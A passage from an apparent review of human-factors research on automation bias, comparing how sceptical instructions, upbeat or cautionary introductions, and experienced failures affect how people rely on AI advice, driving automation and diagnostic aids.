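The instruction had no detectable effect on average trust or distrust. Distrust rose slightly more in the neutral group during the bad phase, perhaps because people who had heard more about errors were less surprised by them. If the instruction did not lower people's initial trust in the AI, the experiments cannot show what would happen if a stronger message lowered it.

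People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice (a correlation of .32) and gained less from right advice (−.26), which is the pattern general suspicion would produce. These correlations don't show that distrust caused the pattern, because people who are good at a task may both trust an adviser less and need it less.

### Whether errors attract attention

A wary reviewer might look harder at an output that seems wrong, even before deciding that it is. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026), a follow-up from the same department, tested whether wrong labels attract this extra attention. It uses "healthy distrust" to mean a careful attitude that stops short of rejecting AI altogether. The follow-up did not include the sceptical instruction.

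In its second experiment, students saw two geometric shapes and one label, "A" or "B", that supposedly applied to both. The shapes flickered a fraction of a second apart, and the students reported which had flickered first. People who attend more to one shape tend to report that it flickered first, so the students' answers show how they divided their attention. The accuracy of their answers gives an estimate of how much they can process per second. Afterwards, they judged whether the label was right for each shape.

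When the label fitted only one of the two shapes, students gave the mislabelled shape 50% of their attention (interval 49% to 51%). They seemed to process slightly less when both shapes were mislabelled (106 flickers per second) than when both were labelled correctly (112), but the difference was uncertain. Students whose processing dropped more were no better at judging the labels.

Difficulty did affect attention, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. In the first experiment, with 32 students and no AI labels, participants gave a hard shape 45% of their attention and an easy one 55%. If reviewers do the same at work, they will pay the least attention to the cases that most need checking. But the students had only a few seconds to classify the shapes, which may have led them to favour the ones they could finish. The hard shapes were also red and the easy ones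 blue, so colour may have contributed.

In a quarter of the trials in the second experiment, students could also act on doubt by asking to see the images again later instead of judging the label at once. Only 12 students ever did this, and most of them did it rarely. The students knew that the "AI" was imaginary and had only a small bonus at stake, so professionals might use such an option more.

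### Videos for and against medical AI

A person's general attitude to AI might matter more than a single instruction. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tried to change radiologists' attitudes before they read mammograms. One group watched a video about the potential of AI in medical diagnosis, another watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third watched one covering both, and a fourth watched none. The researchers compiled the videos from statements by authorities on medical AI, to resemble what radiologists hear in real life.

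The radiologists then rated each breast in 15 mammograms, making 30 ratings per person, on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. For every rating, they could click to see a suggestion that supposedly came from a real AI. The researchers had made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Six were off by one point and two by two points, and half were too high and half too low. Radiologists could also open a heatmap that highlighted suspicious areas and a chart of the features that had supposedly led to the suggestion.

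Diagnostic error did not differ significantly between the four groups. The study also included three groups that tested different kinds of explanation. Across all seven groups, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

This is weak evidence that attitudes don't matter, because the groups were small. The study split 92 radiologists into seven groups, an average of 13 per group. Thirteen people would have made only about 104 ratings where the suggestion was wrong. Even if those ratings were all independent, a comparison between two such groups would usually miss a difference of less than about 17 percentage points, so a video could have had a worthwhile effect that the study didn't detect.

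The gap between 78% and 28% also somewhat overstates the influence of the suggestions, or at least doesn't isolate it. All participants saw the same wrong suggestions on the same images, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. And BI-RADS offers several ratings, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a different wrong rating.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did find a possible effect of the positive video. They looked at cases in which a radiologist saw a correct suggestion and then gave a lower, less suspicious rating. Only 4% of these cases came from people who had watched the positive video, although this group would make up about 14% of the sample if the groups were equal. The video's praise may have made them less inclined to overrule good advice. But the finding is based on a handful of ratings, perhaps from very few people, in an exploratory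 analysis that examined many such patterns.

The researchers suggest that the radiologists' general attitude to AI influenced them less than the images and suggestions in front of them. The videos were about medical AI as a whole, and 71% of the participants had never used an AI or computer-aided detection tool. A radiologist who has just heard that medical AI has limitations still doesn't know whether a particular suggestion is bad.

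A message urging scepticism would also have to overcome a strong tendency to follow the AI's suggestions. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. Sánchez reports that the share of correct ratings among moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, nearly as steep a drop as among beginners.

Wrong AI advice may sway doctors partly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If doctors follow a confident second opinion from any source when they are unsure, changing their view of AI would leave much of the problem in place.

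### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Twenty hours of training is a much stronger intervention than a video, yet planted errors still misled the physicians who received it in the trial that Sánchez reviews. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians, all in Pakistan, had learned what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions as well as their usual resources. Half received the suggestions unaltered, and the other half received versions with the planted errors.

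Three other physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing who had received which suggestions. Physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% and those with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

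Only three of the six cases contained errors, so a 14-point difference across all six implies a difference of about 28 points on the flawed cases, if the sound suggestions helped both groups equally. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The loss was therefore probably even larger among those who read a flawed suggestion.

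Some of this loss may come from not receiving good suggestions. The comparison group received them, and no group worked without AI, so the trial cannot separate the harm of being misled from the benefit of good advice. It also cannot show how much the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of general instruction, including instruction in critical evaluation, does not make physicians immune to being misled by AI.

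### Why asking for scepticism did so little

Sceptical people may doubt correct advice as well as wrong advice, but this explains little of the main result, since the sceptical group accepted almost as much correct advice (85.1%) as the neutral group (85.9%). The explanation does fit the correlations in the Paderborn experiments, where more distrustful participants benefited less from correct advice.

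Participants' lack of skill explains more. Judging by the counts in the Paderborn experiments, they classified about 66% of images correctly on their own. Someone who is right 66% of the time and cannot tell which advice is wrong does best to follow any adviser who is right more often. The AI met this condition in seven of the nine blocks. Scepticism would have helped only in the other two, and participants could not have known in advance which blocks those would be. If they had followed every suggestion, they would have classified about 80% of images correctly, which is almost exactly what they achieved.

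Participants had some idea of which advice was wrong, but telling them to use their judgement did not make them better at spotting it. When the AI contradicted their answer from the first session, they switched to its answer 74% of the time if the AI was right and about 35% of the time if it was wrong. The instruction changed neither figure by as much as one percentage point.

The general warning reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's simulated clinic, but the task there was much easier, because a warned participant could see the mistake by looking at the picture. When radiologists in the mammography study disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. Making them disagree more often would probably have lowered their accuracy, unless the extra disagreements were correct much more often.

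Experience can help readers catch the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, and the most experienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues were still badly misled. Expertise seems to help most when the reader can recognise the AI's particular error, such as mistaking a normal variation in a blood vessel for an aneurysm.

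People may also have been checking already. The neutral group in Paderborn rejected more than half of the wrong advice without any encouragement. Its members had just spent a session classifying images alone, and they knew that the AI made errors. The radiologists spent 1.3 minutes on each mammogram, which is comparable with normal clinical practice, and those who saw the critical video did not take significantly longer than the others.

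Even if participants were already checking, further checking could still have helped. Radiologists were more accurate on the mammograms they spent longer on, and the Paderborn participants gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. To find out whether an instruction fails because people ignore it or because they cannot act on it, researchers would need to give it to people of known skill and record how long they examine each case. An organisation can also build skill, for instance by letting people practise on the system's failures, whereas an instruction to be careful relies on skill they already have.

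## Upbeat and cautionary introductions to driving automation

Participants in the Paderborn experiments often couldn't tell which advice was wrong, so telling them to be sceptical could do little to help. Drivers are in a better position, because anyone with a licence can recognise a stationary car in the lane ahead and knows how to steer round it. Drivers who hit one while automation is in control probably weren't looking or didn't expect to have to act, and what they heard about the automation beforehand could affect both their attention and their expectations.

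Researchers have compared how upbeat and cautionary introductions to driving automation affect where drivers look and whether they crash. They have studied two levels of automation. With *Level 2*, the car controls its speed and lane position, but the driver must supervise it throughout, watching the road and staying ready to take over without notice. With *Level 3*, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver can attend to something else but may have to take over when the car signals.

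### Six collisions against none

The clearest effect on safety was found in a German simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018). They gave 40 people an introduction meant to either raise or lower their trust in a Level 3 car, then had them complete a 17-minute motorway drive. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, describe this experiment as background to their own. *Driver Research*, an article by the driver-training company FAAC, explains how the two introductions differed.

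Both groups watched the same video about how automated driving works, except that the trust-lowered group's version ended with a clip of a person taking over from the car in a harmless situation. In a written overview of the system, the trust-lowered group read that they might have to take over at any time, and the trust-promoted group read that this was possible but unlikely. Finally, everyone took a practice drive of about two minutes, during which the car prompted them to take over. The trust-promoted group did so on an empty road, while the trust-lowered group had to do so at short notice to avoid hitting a broken-down vehicle.

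During the main drive, participants had another task to do between three test situations. In one of these situations, they had to take over to avoid a collision. The trust-promoted group took an average of 1,154 milliseconds longer to take over than the trust-lowered group, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 32 metres. Six people in the trust-promoted group hit the obstacle, compared with none in the trust-lowered group. The trust-promoted group also spent more of the drive looking at the other task and less looking at the road and instruments.

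If each group had 20 people, six collisions in one group and none in the other would be unlikely by chance (p of about .02). But zero collisions among 20 people is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 17%, so the experiment doesn't show that a cautionary introduction makes drivers safe.

In the other two situations, taking over was optional. According to the study's abstract, the trust-promoted group had higher odds of overruling the car, by a factor of 3.65 in one situation and 5 in the other. Singer and Jenness report the opposite for a situation where the safety of the car's performance was questionable, and FAAC also reports that the trust-lowered group took control more often. These two accounts fit the rest of the results, so the abstract probably reversed the groups.

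If so, the trust-lowered group intervened more both when it had to and when it didn't. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from a greater general readiness to take over (a shift in criterion) rather than a better sense of when a take-over was needed. That readiness is usually worthwhile on a motorway, because missing a necessary take-over can be fatal, while an unnecessary one takes the driver little effort.

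It is harder to say which part of the introduction prevented the collisions. The trust-lowered group had already practised an emergency much like the one in the test, and that practice alone may have made them react faster, whatever they had read. The experiment also had no neutral group. FAAC calls the trust-promoted participants a control group, but they had read that they were unlikely to have to take over. This reassurance may have slowed their reactions, in which case the difference between the groups partly reflects the harm done by an upbeat introduction.

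### One car under two names

Singer and Jenness tested gentler messages on a real road. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car before, and introduced them to Cadillac's Super Cruise under one of two other names, in a car with its logos covered. Half learned about "DriveAssist", in materials that stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about "AutonoDrive", in materials that stressed the system's capabilities and how much work it saved the driver.

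Neither version left out important safety information or included anything false. The researchers changed the emphasis through wording, pictures and delivery. A photograph in the DriveAssist booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive driver was smiling with both hands behind the head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic except when listing the system's limits, which he read quickly in a flat voice. Some participants got a demonstration on the road instead of a booklet or video. For AutonoDrive, the demonstrator raised his hands dramatically from the wheel and vouched for the system's reliability.

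Participants then filled in a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway with a researcher beside them, and filled in another.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, first sample of driving | 61% of the time | 81% of the time |
| Hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% of the time | 88% of the time |
| Feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% of the time | 70% of the time |
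| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% of drivers | 23% of drivers |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% of drivers | 44% of drivers |
| Knew after the drive that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind | 89% of drivers | 69% of drivers |

In the questionnaire before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly answered that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. But the groups differed in what they thought the car would do by itself. The questionnaire described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and asked whether the system would act to avoid them. The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that it would in all eight cases, although the system was unlikely to do enough in most of them. This group was also more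 willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

An organisation that tested users only on their duties would have passed both groups. It would have found the difference only by asking them what the system does in particular situations.

Super Cruise allows drivers to let go of the wheel, so the difference in hand position is not evidence of misuse. A camera monitors the driver's face and eyes, and the car issues alerts if the driver looks away for several seconds, which limited how inattentive either group could become. The researchers treated hands and feet away from the controls as a sign of confidence and didn't compare where the two groups looked.

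At the eastern end of the route, the car reached the edge of the area where the system worked and handed back control without advance notice, using only a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel. The 23% and 6% of drivers who took more than five seconds to respond were roughly nine people and two people. A fact sheet on the study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), presents this difference as a finding. But the researchers had chosen four seconds as the limit for an acceptable response, and by that measure the version drivers received had no significant effect (p = .22).

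The study was too small to rule out an effect on response times. With about 38 drivers in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rates were around 6% in one group and 29% in the other. The presence of a researcher also made the response times less reliable. Researchers told some drivers to take the wheel when they were slow to do so, and drivers may have waited because they assumed the expert beside them would speak up if anything was wrong.

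### More confidence after an uneventful drive

After the drive, the two groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collision questions. Experience did not seem to have corrected the effect of the upbeat materials, since the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The groups came closer because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the eight questions.

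The DriveAssist group also became more confident that the car could do things it cannot. The share who wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% before driving to 62% afterwards. The drive had given them no reason to think so, since it was on a quiet motorway in dry weather and daylight. Singer and Jenness suggest that participants had a good general impression of the system and extended it to situations they had never seen it handle.

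An earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness summarise, was more encouraging. Fifty-one people each read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. One description was correct, one left out possible problems, and one included problems that did not exist. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate. Trust fell in the group whose description left out problems, and ended lower than in either of the other groups. Singer and Jenness think that drivers in their own study kept their false beliefs because they rarely met a situation that could test those beliefs. In a later study by Beggiato and others, drivers used adaptive cruise control on the same route ten times, and tended to forget the limits they had learned about but never encountered.

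Any cautionary introduction to a reliable system has this problem, because most of a user's experience will seem to contradict even an accurate warning.

A demonstration may have a similar effect to an uneventful drive. Drivers who were given a demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the booklet and 49% for those who watched the video. They were also the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds when the system handed back control (p = .043 for the difference between the three kinds of training). Yet they rated their training more useful than the video group rated theirs for learning how to switch the system on. Watching the system perform well for several miles seems to have reassured people, so an onboarding session that users like may still leave them slower to take over.

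### What a product name can do

The name of a system is often the first thing people learn about it. Singer and Jenness cite surveys by Nees and by Teoh about the names of Level 2 systems already on the market. People associated "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system, with a higher level of automation than the other names, and were more likely to think it safe to do other things while using a system with that name. After investigating a fatal crash, a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board expressed concern that the name might lead drivers to think they don't need to pay attention.

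These surveys measured what people think a name means, not how they drive. The experiment with AutonoDrive and DriveAssist did measure driving, but it changed the pictures, the wording and the demonstrator's behaviour along with the name, so it cannot show how much the name contributed.

After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the system's name made it sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Singer and Jenness suggest that a brand name may influence people even when they recognise that it exaggerates. This is possible, but they compared whole groups, so the people who recognised the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the car.

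### Separating the description from the car

Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters could not separate the effect of a description from the effect of the system itself. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) separated these effects by varying the description and the system independently. They worked at Virginia Tech on a project for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

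The researchers modified an Infiniti's steering so they could switch it between a strong and a weak version. The strong version kept the car in the middle of the lane and managed most curves. The weak one sometimes let the car wander from side to side and needed the driver's help on curves. Of the 96 drivers, some heard that they might have to intervene "in rare circumstances" and others that they would "likely need to intervene". Each description was accurate for some drivers and inaccurate for others, so the messages differed in their facts as well as emphasis.

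Participants drove 36 miles on public roads. Those who had received the upbeat description were more likely to have their hands off the wheel most of the time (odds ratio 3.1, 95% interval 1.0 to 9.3). If a quarter of the cautiously trained drivers did this, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean that about half of the others did. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The actual quality of the steering made no significant difference to how often people took their hands off the wheel.

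They then moved to a test track, where the researchers asked them to text or watch videos on a phone during some laps, as much as they felt comfortable. The description had no significant effect on hand position overall, and its effect on attention depended on the car. In a car with strong steering, drivers who had heard the upbeat description spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time looking away from the road than those who had heard the cautious one. In a car with weak steering, they spent about 4 points less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Perhaps drivers could see that the weak car needed watching, whereas the strong car seemed to confirm what the upbeat group had heard. If so, a cautious description is most useful when a system performs well, because people then see little reason to be careful.

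Doing another task affected where drivers looked much more than the introduction they had heard did. Compared with driving without another task, texting increased the share of time they spent looking away from the road by about 64 percentage points, and watching a video increased it by about 35.

Halfway through the track session, each driver faced one of two emergencies without any warning from the car. Either a safety driver in the back seat used hidden controls to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking, or the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a slower one. Just before the emergency, drivers given the upbeat description were again more likely to have their hands off the wheel. But the description had no significant effect on how long drivers took to resolve the emergency.

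That result is weak evidence that descriptions don't matter in an emergency. The test statistic corresponds to a p of about .09, so a real effect is still possible. The measure also doesn't distinguish drivers who were slow to understand what was happening from drivers who were supervising the car and chose to let it respond. The cruise control could slow the car by itself when the slower vehicle appeared, and several drivers who were watching the road said they didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

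The emergency made drivers more careful, whatever they had heard beforehand. In the remaining laps, they were less likely to have their hands off the wheel, and they looked away from the road less, by 3.2 percentage points on average and by 8 points while watching videos, even though the researchers had told them there would be no more planned surprises. Every driver went through an emergency, so there was no comparison group, and some of the change could be due to drivers growing tired of the phone tasks. Their ratings of trust in the steering did not fall significantly after the emergency, and rose over the whole session.

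### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments at Volvo Cars with drivers who knew the system's limits and kept their eyes on the road. Of the 76 drivers, 21 still crashed into an obstacle they were looking at.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the same 76 drivers in more detail. Before driving, 16 received written instructions and 60 received more detailed classroom training. They learned that they had to supervise the car continuously, could steer or brake at any time, and would need to step in for hazards such as potholes or objects in the lane. A test leader in the back seat sent a reminder to the dashboard whenever a driver looked away from the road for too long or too often.

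The car then followed another vehicle round a test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat controlled it to simulate very reliable automation. At the end, participants briefly saw a large rubbish bag or an inflatable car from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they reached it. The object reappeared when the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes. Participants were then about 60 metres away and had three seconds to act. The car did not brake or warn them.

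Victor and colleagues call the cause an "expectation mismatch". The drivers saw the object, but they expected the car to deal with it, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. When they realised it wouldn't, they had little or no time left. The researchers conclude that drivers supervising a car must understand that they have to act, and that watching the road is not enough. Interviews after the drive support this account. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel.

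Drivers crashed about as often when the object looked like a car as when it was a rubbish bag, which suggests they didn't hit the bag just because they judged it harmless.

The explanation has some weaknesses. Drivers who had just crashed may have said they trusted the car because this seemed the best excuse. They also rated their trust only after the event, so the finding that every driver who crashed had high trust may partly reflect hindsight. Among those who avoided the object, 74% also said they had expected the car to act or had been unsure whether it would, so many people apparently had the wrong expectation but abandoned it in time.

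*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) analysed how 54 of the drivers had behaved during the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road less, stared too fixedly at its centre or responded slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common of these patterns, and Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had done so. Although drivers were looking at the obstacle when they hit it, many had therefore been less engaged beforehand. A person who has watched the road only intermittently may need longer to work out what an object in the lane means.

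Even after a clear explanation of the car's limits and reminders to pay attention, more than a quarter of drivers were unprepared for a failure of the kind the explanation had described. The instructions may still have helped, but every driver received some, so there is no way to know how many would have crashed without them.

In the same Volvo experiments, requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes or make them respond sooner. This weakens the case that the introductions studied in the United States affected safety, because their most consistent effect on behaviour was to change how often drivers let go of the wheel.

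### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Drivers | What differed between groups | The critical event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Körber, Baseler and Bengler | 40 | Video, text and practice drive | Car asks driver to take over before an obstacle | 6 collisions against 0 |
| Singer and Jenness | 90 | Name, wording, pictures and manner | Car hands back control on a clear road | No significant difference at four seconds |
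| Russell and colleagues | 96 | Description of how often to intervene | Lane departure or slower vehicle, no warning | No significant difference in time to resolve |
| Victor and colleagues | 76 | All drivers heard about the limits | Obstacle in the lane, no warning | 21 collisions |

Of the three studies that compared introductions, only the smallest found a clear effect on what happened in the emergency. Small studies detect only large effects, and they often overestimate the effects they find. Chance is therefore a likely reason for the difference between the studies, but there are other likely reasons too.

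Körber, Baseler and Bengler used the strongest intervention. Their cautious group watched a film of a take-over, read that one could happen at any time and then performed one under pressure. The American drivers only heard, read or watched different descriptions. Even the strongest materials covered take-overs, limits and responsibility, and none of the four studies told drivers that the automation itself was dangerous or had bad motives. All four therefore tested ordinary risk framing, although the risk was a crash.

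The emergencies also required different things of the driver. In the German simulator, the car requested a take-over, so drivers didn't have to work out that they needed to act. A cautious introduction could help by keeping their eyes closer to the road, so that they understood the scene sooner when the request came. In the Volvo experiments, the car kept driving without requesting a take-over, and drivers had to conclude for themselves that it would not act. To do so, they had to recognise the object as one of the hazards they had heard about, and a general reminder to pay attention was not enough for that.

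In the simulator experiment by Li and colleagues, the wording made no significant difference, and drivers also knew when they had to judge the system. The same people saw both kinds of message, and some may have noticed that the messages were equivalent. Average trust was slightly higher after the wording about failure (3.56 out of 5, against 3.47), but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers told participants that each drive involved a system from a different supplier, so the experiment could not test whether a message helps people stay alert as they grow used to one system.

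The most important difference between these experiments and ordinary driving may be how long people use the automation. In the German experiment, the drive lasted 17 minutes, and the trust-lowered group had practised an emergency just before it. The Volvo drivers supervised a faultless car for 30 minutes before they had to act, but owners of such cars may drive for months without needing to intervene. None of the four studies followed drivers for that long. The DriveAssist group grew more confident after a single trip, which suggests that a cautious introduction would lose some of its effect, possibly well before the first serious failure.

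For this reason, Victor and colleagues recommend changing the automation instead of relying on better instructions. They argue that a car should either not depend on the driver to step in or make it unmistakable that the driver still has to lead and share control. Tivesten and colleagues propose a more limited remedy for cars that can track the driver's eyes. They combined the three warning signs in an algorithm that very accurately identified the drivers who went on to crash. They suggest that a car could use it to reduce or switch off its assistance when a driver is not engaged enough. Unlike an introduction read on the first day, the algorithm would respond to how a driver is behaving on the day the car fails. However, it may be less accurate for other people on other roads, because they developed it on drivers from the Volvo experiments.

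## Being told of failures, seeing them, and learning where they occur

Drivers in the Virginia Tech experiment watched the road more closely after a staged emergency, whatever they had heard about the car beforehand. Seeing automation fail may teach people something that hearing about failures does not. Researchers in Berlin tested this by telling all participants that an automated aid could fail, but letting only some see it fail during training.

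### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within limits. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Before ordering the repair, participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the past four minutes. They also have to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, which competes with supervision for their attention.

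Each reading stays hidden until someone clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer logs what each person looked at. For every diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it, then measured what share of them the participant opened before ordering a repair. A score of 1 means a full check, and 0 means accepting the diagnosis without looking at anything. Judging whether someone was complacent requires a standard for how much they should have checked, and the list provides one.

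Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task with 24 people. One group saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, and the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked little. But when the aid raised no alarm, the first group looked at the readings no more often than the second, because they had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still assumed it would detect any fault.

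The companion experiment by Bahner and colleagues used missed faults instead. All 23 engineering students in the analysis heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for one group but missed two of ten for the other, and the experimenter made sure the second group knew about the misses. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most correctly, but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

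While the aid reported no fault, the group that had seen it miss faults opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only been warned. When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the warned group (about eight of ten people) failed to notice before the situation became critical, compared with 18% of the group with experience (about two of eleven). The groups were small, but a difference that large is unlikely by chance (p < .01).

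When the aid missed a second fault, the groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice). The warned group had learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in training. In a real plant, unlike in a simulator, the first missed fault may cause an accident.

Seeing the aid miss faults did not help participants catch its wrong diagnosis. All of them had seen it miss two of the previous four faults, but 74% still followed the diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. The misses gave them good reason to doubt the aid, but they apparently doubted only its alarms and not its diagnoses. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it.

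### One failure remembered for two hours

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether people who have received a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid are less likely to be misled by a later one. The participants were 88 engineering students who had passed a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to always cross-check it. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end.

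Of the students who had seen only correct diagnoses, 20.4% (nine people) followed the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% (two people) of those who had seen an earlier failure. The difference is statistically significant, but with so few people the size of the effect is uncertain. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference.

Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0% for the others. The failure also sharply reduced their trust in the aid. Trust recovered slowly over the next hour and a half but never reached the other group's level. Two hours is longer than most experiments in this field, but much shorter than a working week.

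Telling people to check everything would not have prevented all the errors. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, six had skipped necessary readings, but the other five had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five seem to have looked at the numbers without properly taking them in, and the fifth apparently noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway.

### Explaining automation bias

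A trainer can explain how people come to miss failures instead of letting trainees experience them. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in simulated flight for NASA. In *Automation*, Skitka describes two experiments in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map.

In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They were told that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, while the gauges and the map were always right. Of the six events that the aid missed, these students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 among students without an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong directions. They made these mistakes even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it detected about 81% of events when it detected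 94%. As in the simulated clinic, knowing that the system made errors was not enough for users to catch them reliably.

The second experiment gave 144 students, working alone or in pairs, one of three instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments, and a second that they must. A third group was told that they must check, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids, that this leads to two kinds of error, and how to avoid each. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every direction.

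| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation did not reduce errors of omission. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of their instructions. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member had a significant effect on either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), an article on the crew experiment, also concludes that the training reduced errors of commission but not of omission.

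Skitka also reports that the explanation worked better than "you must check" alone, but the averages and standard deviations in the NASA report do not clearly support this. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between permission to check (3.84) and an order with an explanation (2.59) is unlikely to be due to chance (p of about .02). The difference between the order alone (3.31) and the order with an explanation could easily be. The experiment therefore shows that an order to check combined with an explanation works better than permission to check, but not how much the explanation contributed.

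The training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it, since even the best-instructed students followed over 40% of the wrong directions. In the Berlin experiments, in which Dietrich Manzey took part, a single earlier failure reduced the bias further. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known summary of the field by Raja Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results here support that conclusion only if "prevented" means eliminated.

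The review also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency. This fits the Berlin results, because practice with an aid that never fails gives people no experience of failure. In the experiment on missed faults, the warned group had practised for as long as the other group, and most of them still missed the first fault the aid failed to report.

### Describing the cases an AI gets wrong

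Seeing a failure seems to help users mainly with later failures of the same kind. Onboarding could cover more kinds by describing them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions with 225 people recruited online, who judged whether reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds.

For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help plus descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Everyone labelled 30 items, ten of them from two groups that the AI handled much worse than the rest. On those ten, people given the descriptions saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

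The descriptions raised people's accuracy in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's errors on items with a description, and they tended to follow the AI more on items without one. The descriptions did not significantly affect how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

The benefit depended on the task. A description adds little if people can already see that the AI is wrong, or if they don't know the right answer once they reject the AI's. Someone who rejects the AI's name for a bird, for example, still has to choose among all the other birds, while someone who rejects "fake" has only "genuine" left. Each group also had only 25 people, so a difference had to be at least 0.8 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiment could therefore have missed useful effects and may have overestimated those it found.

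### Suspicion in the right place

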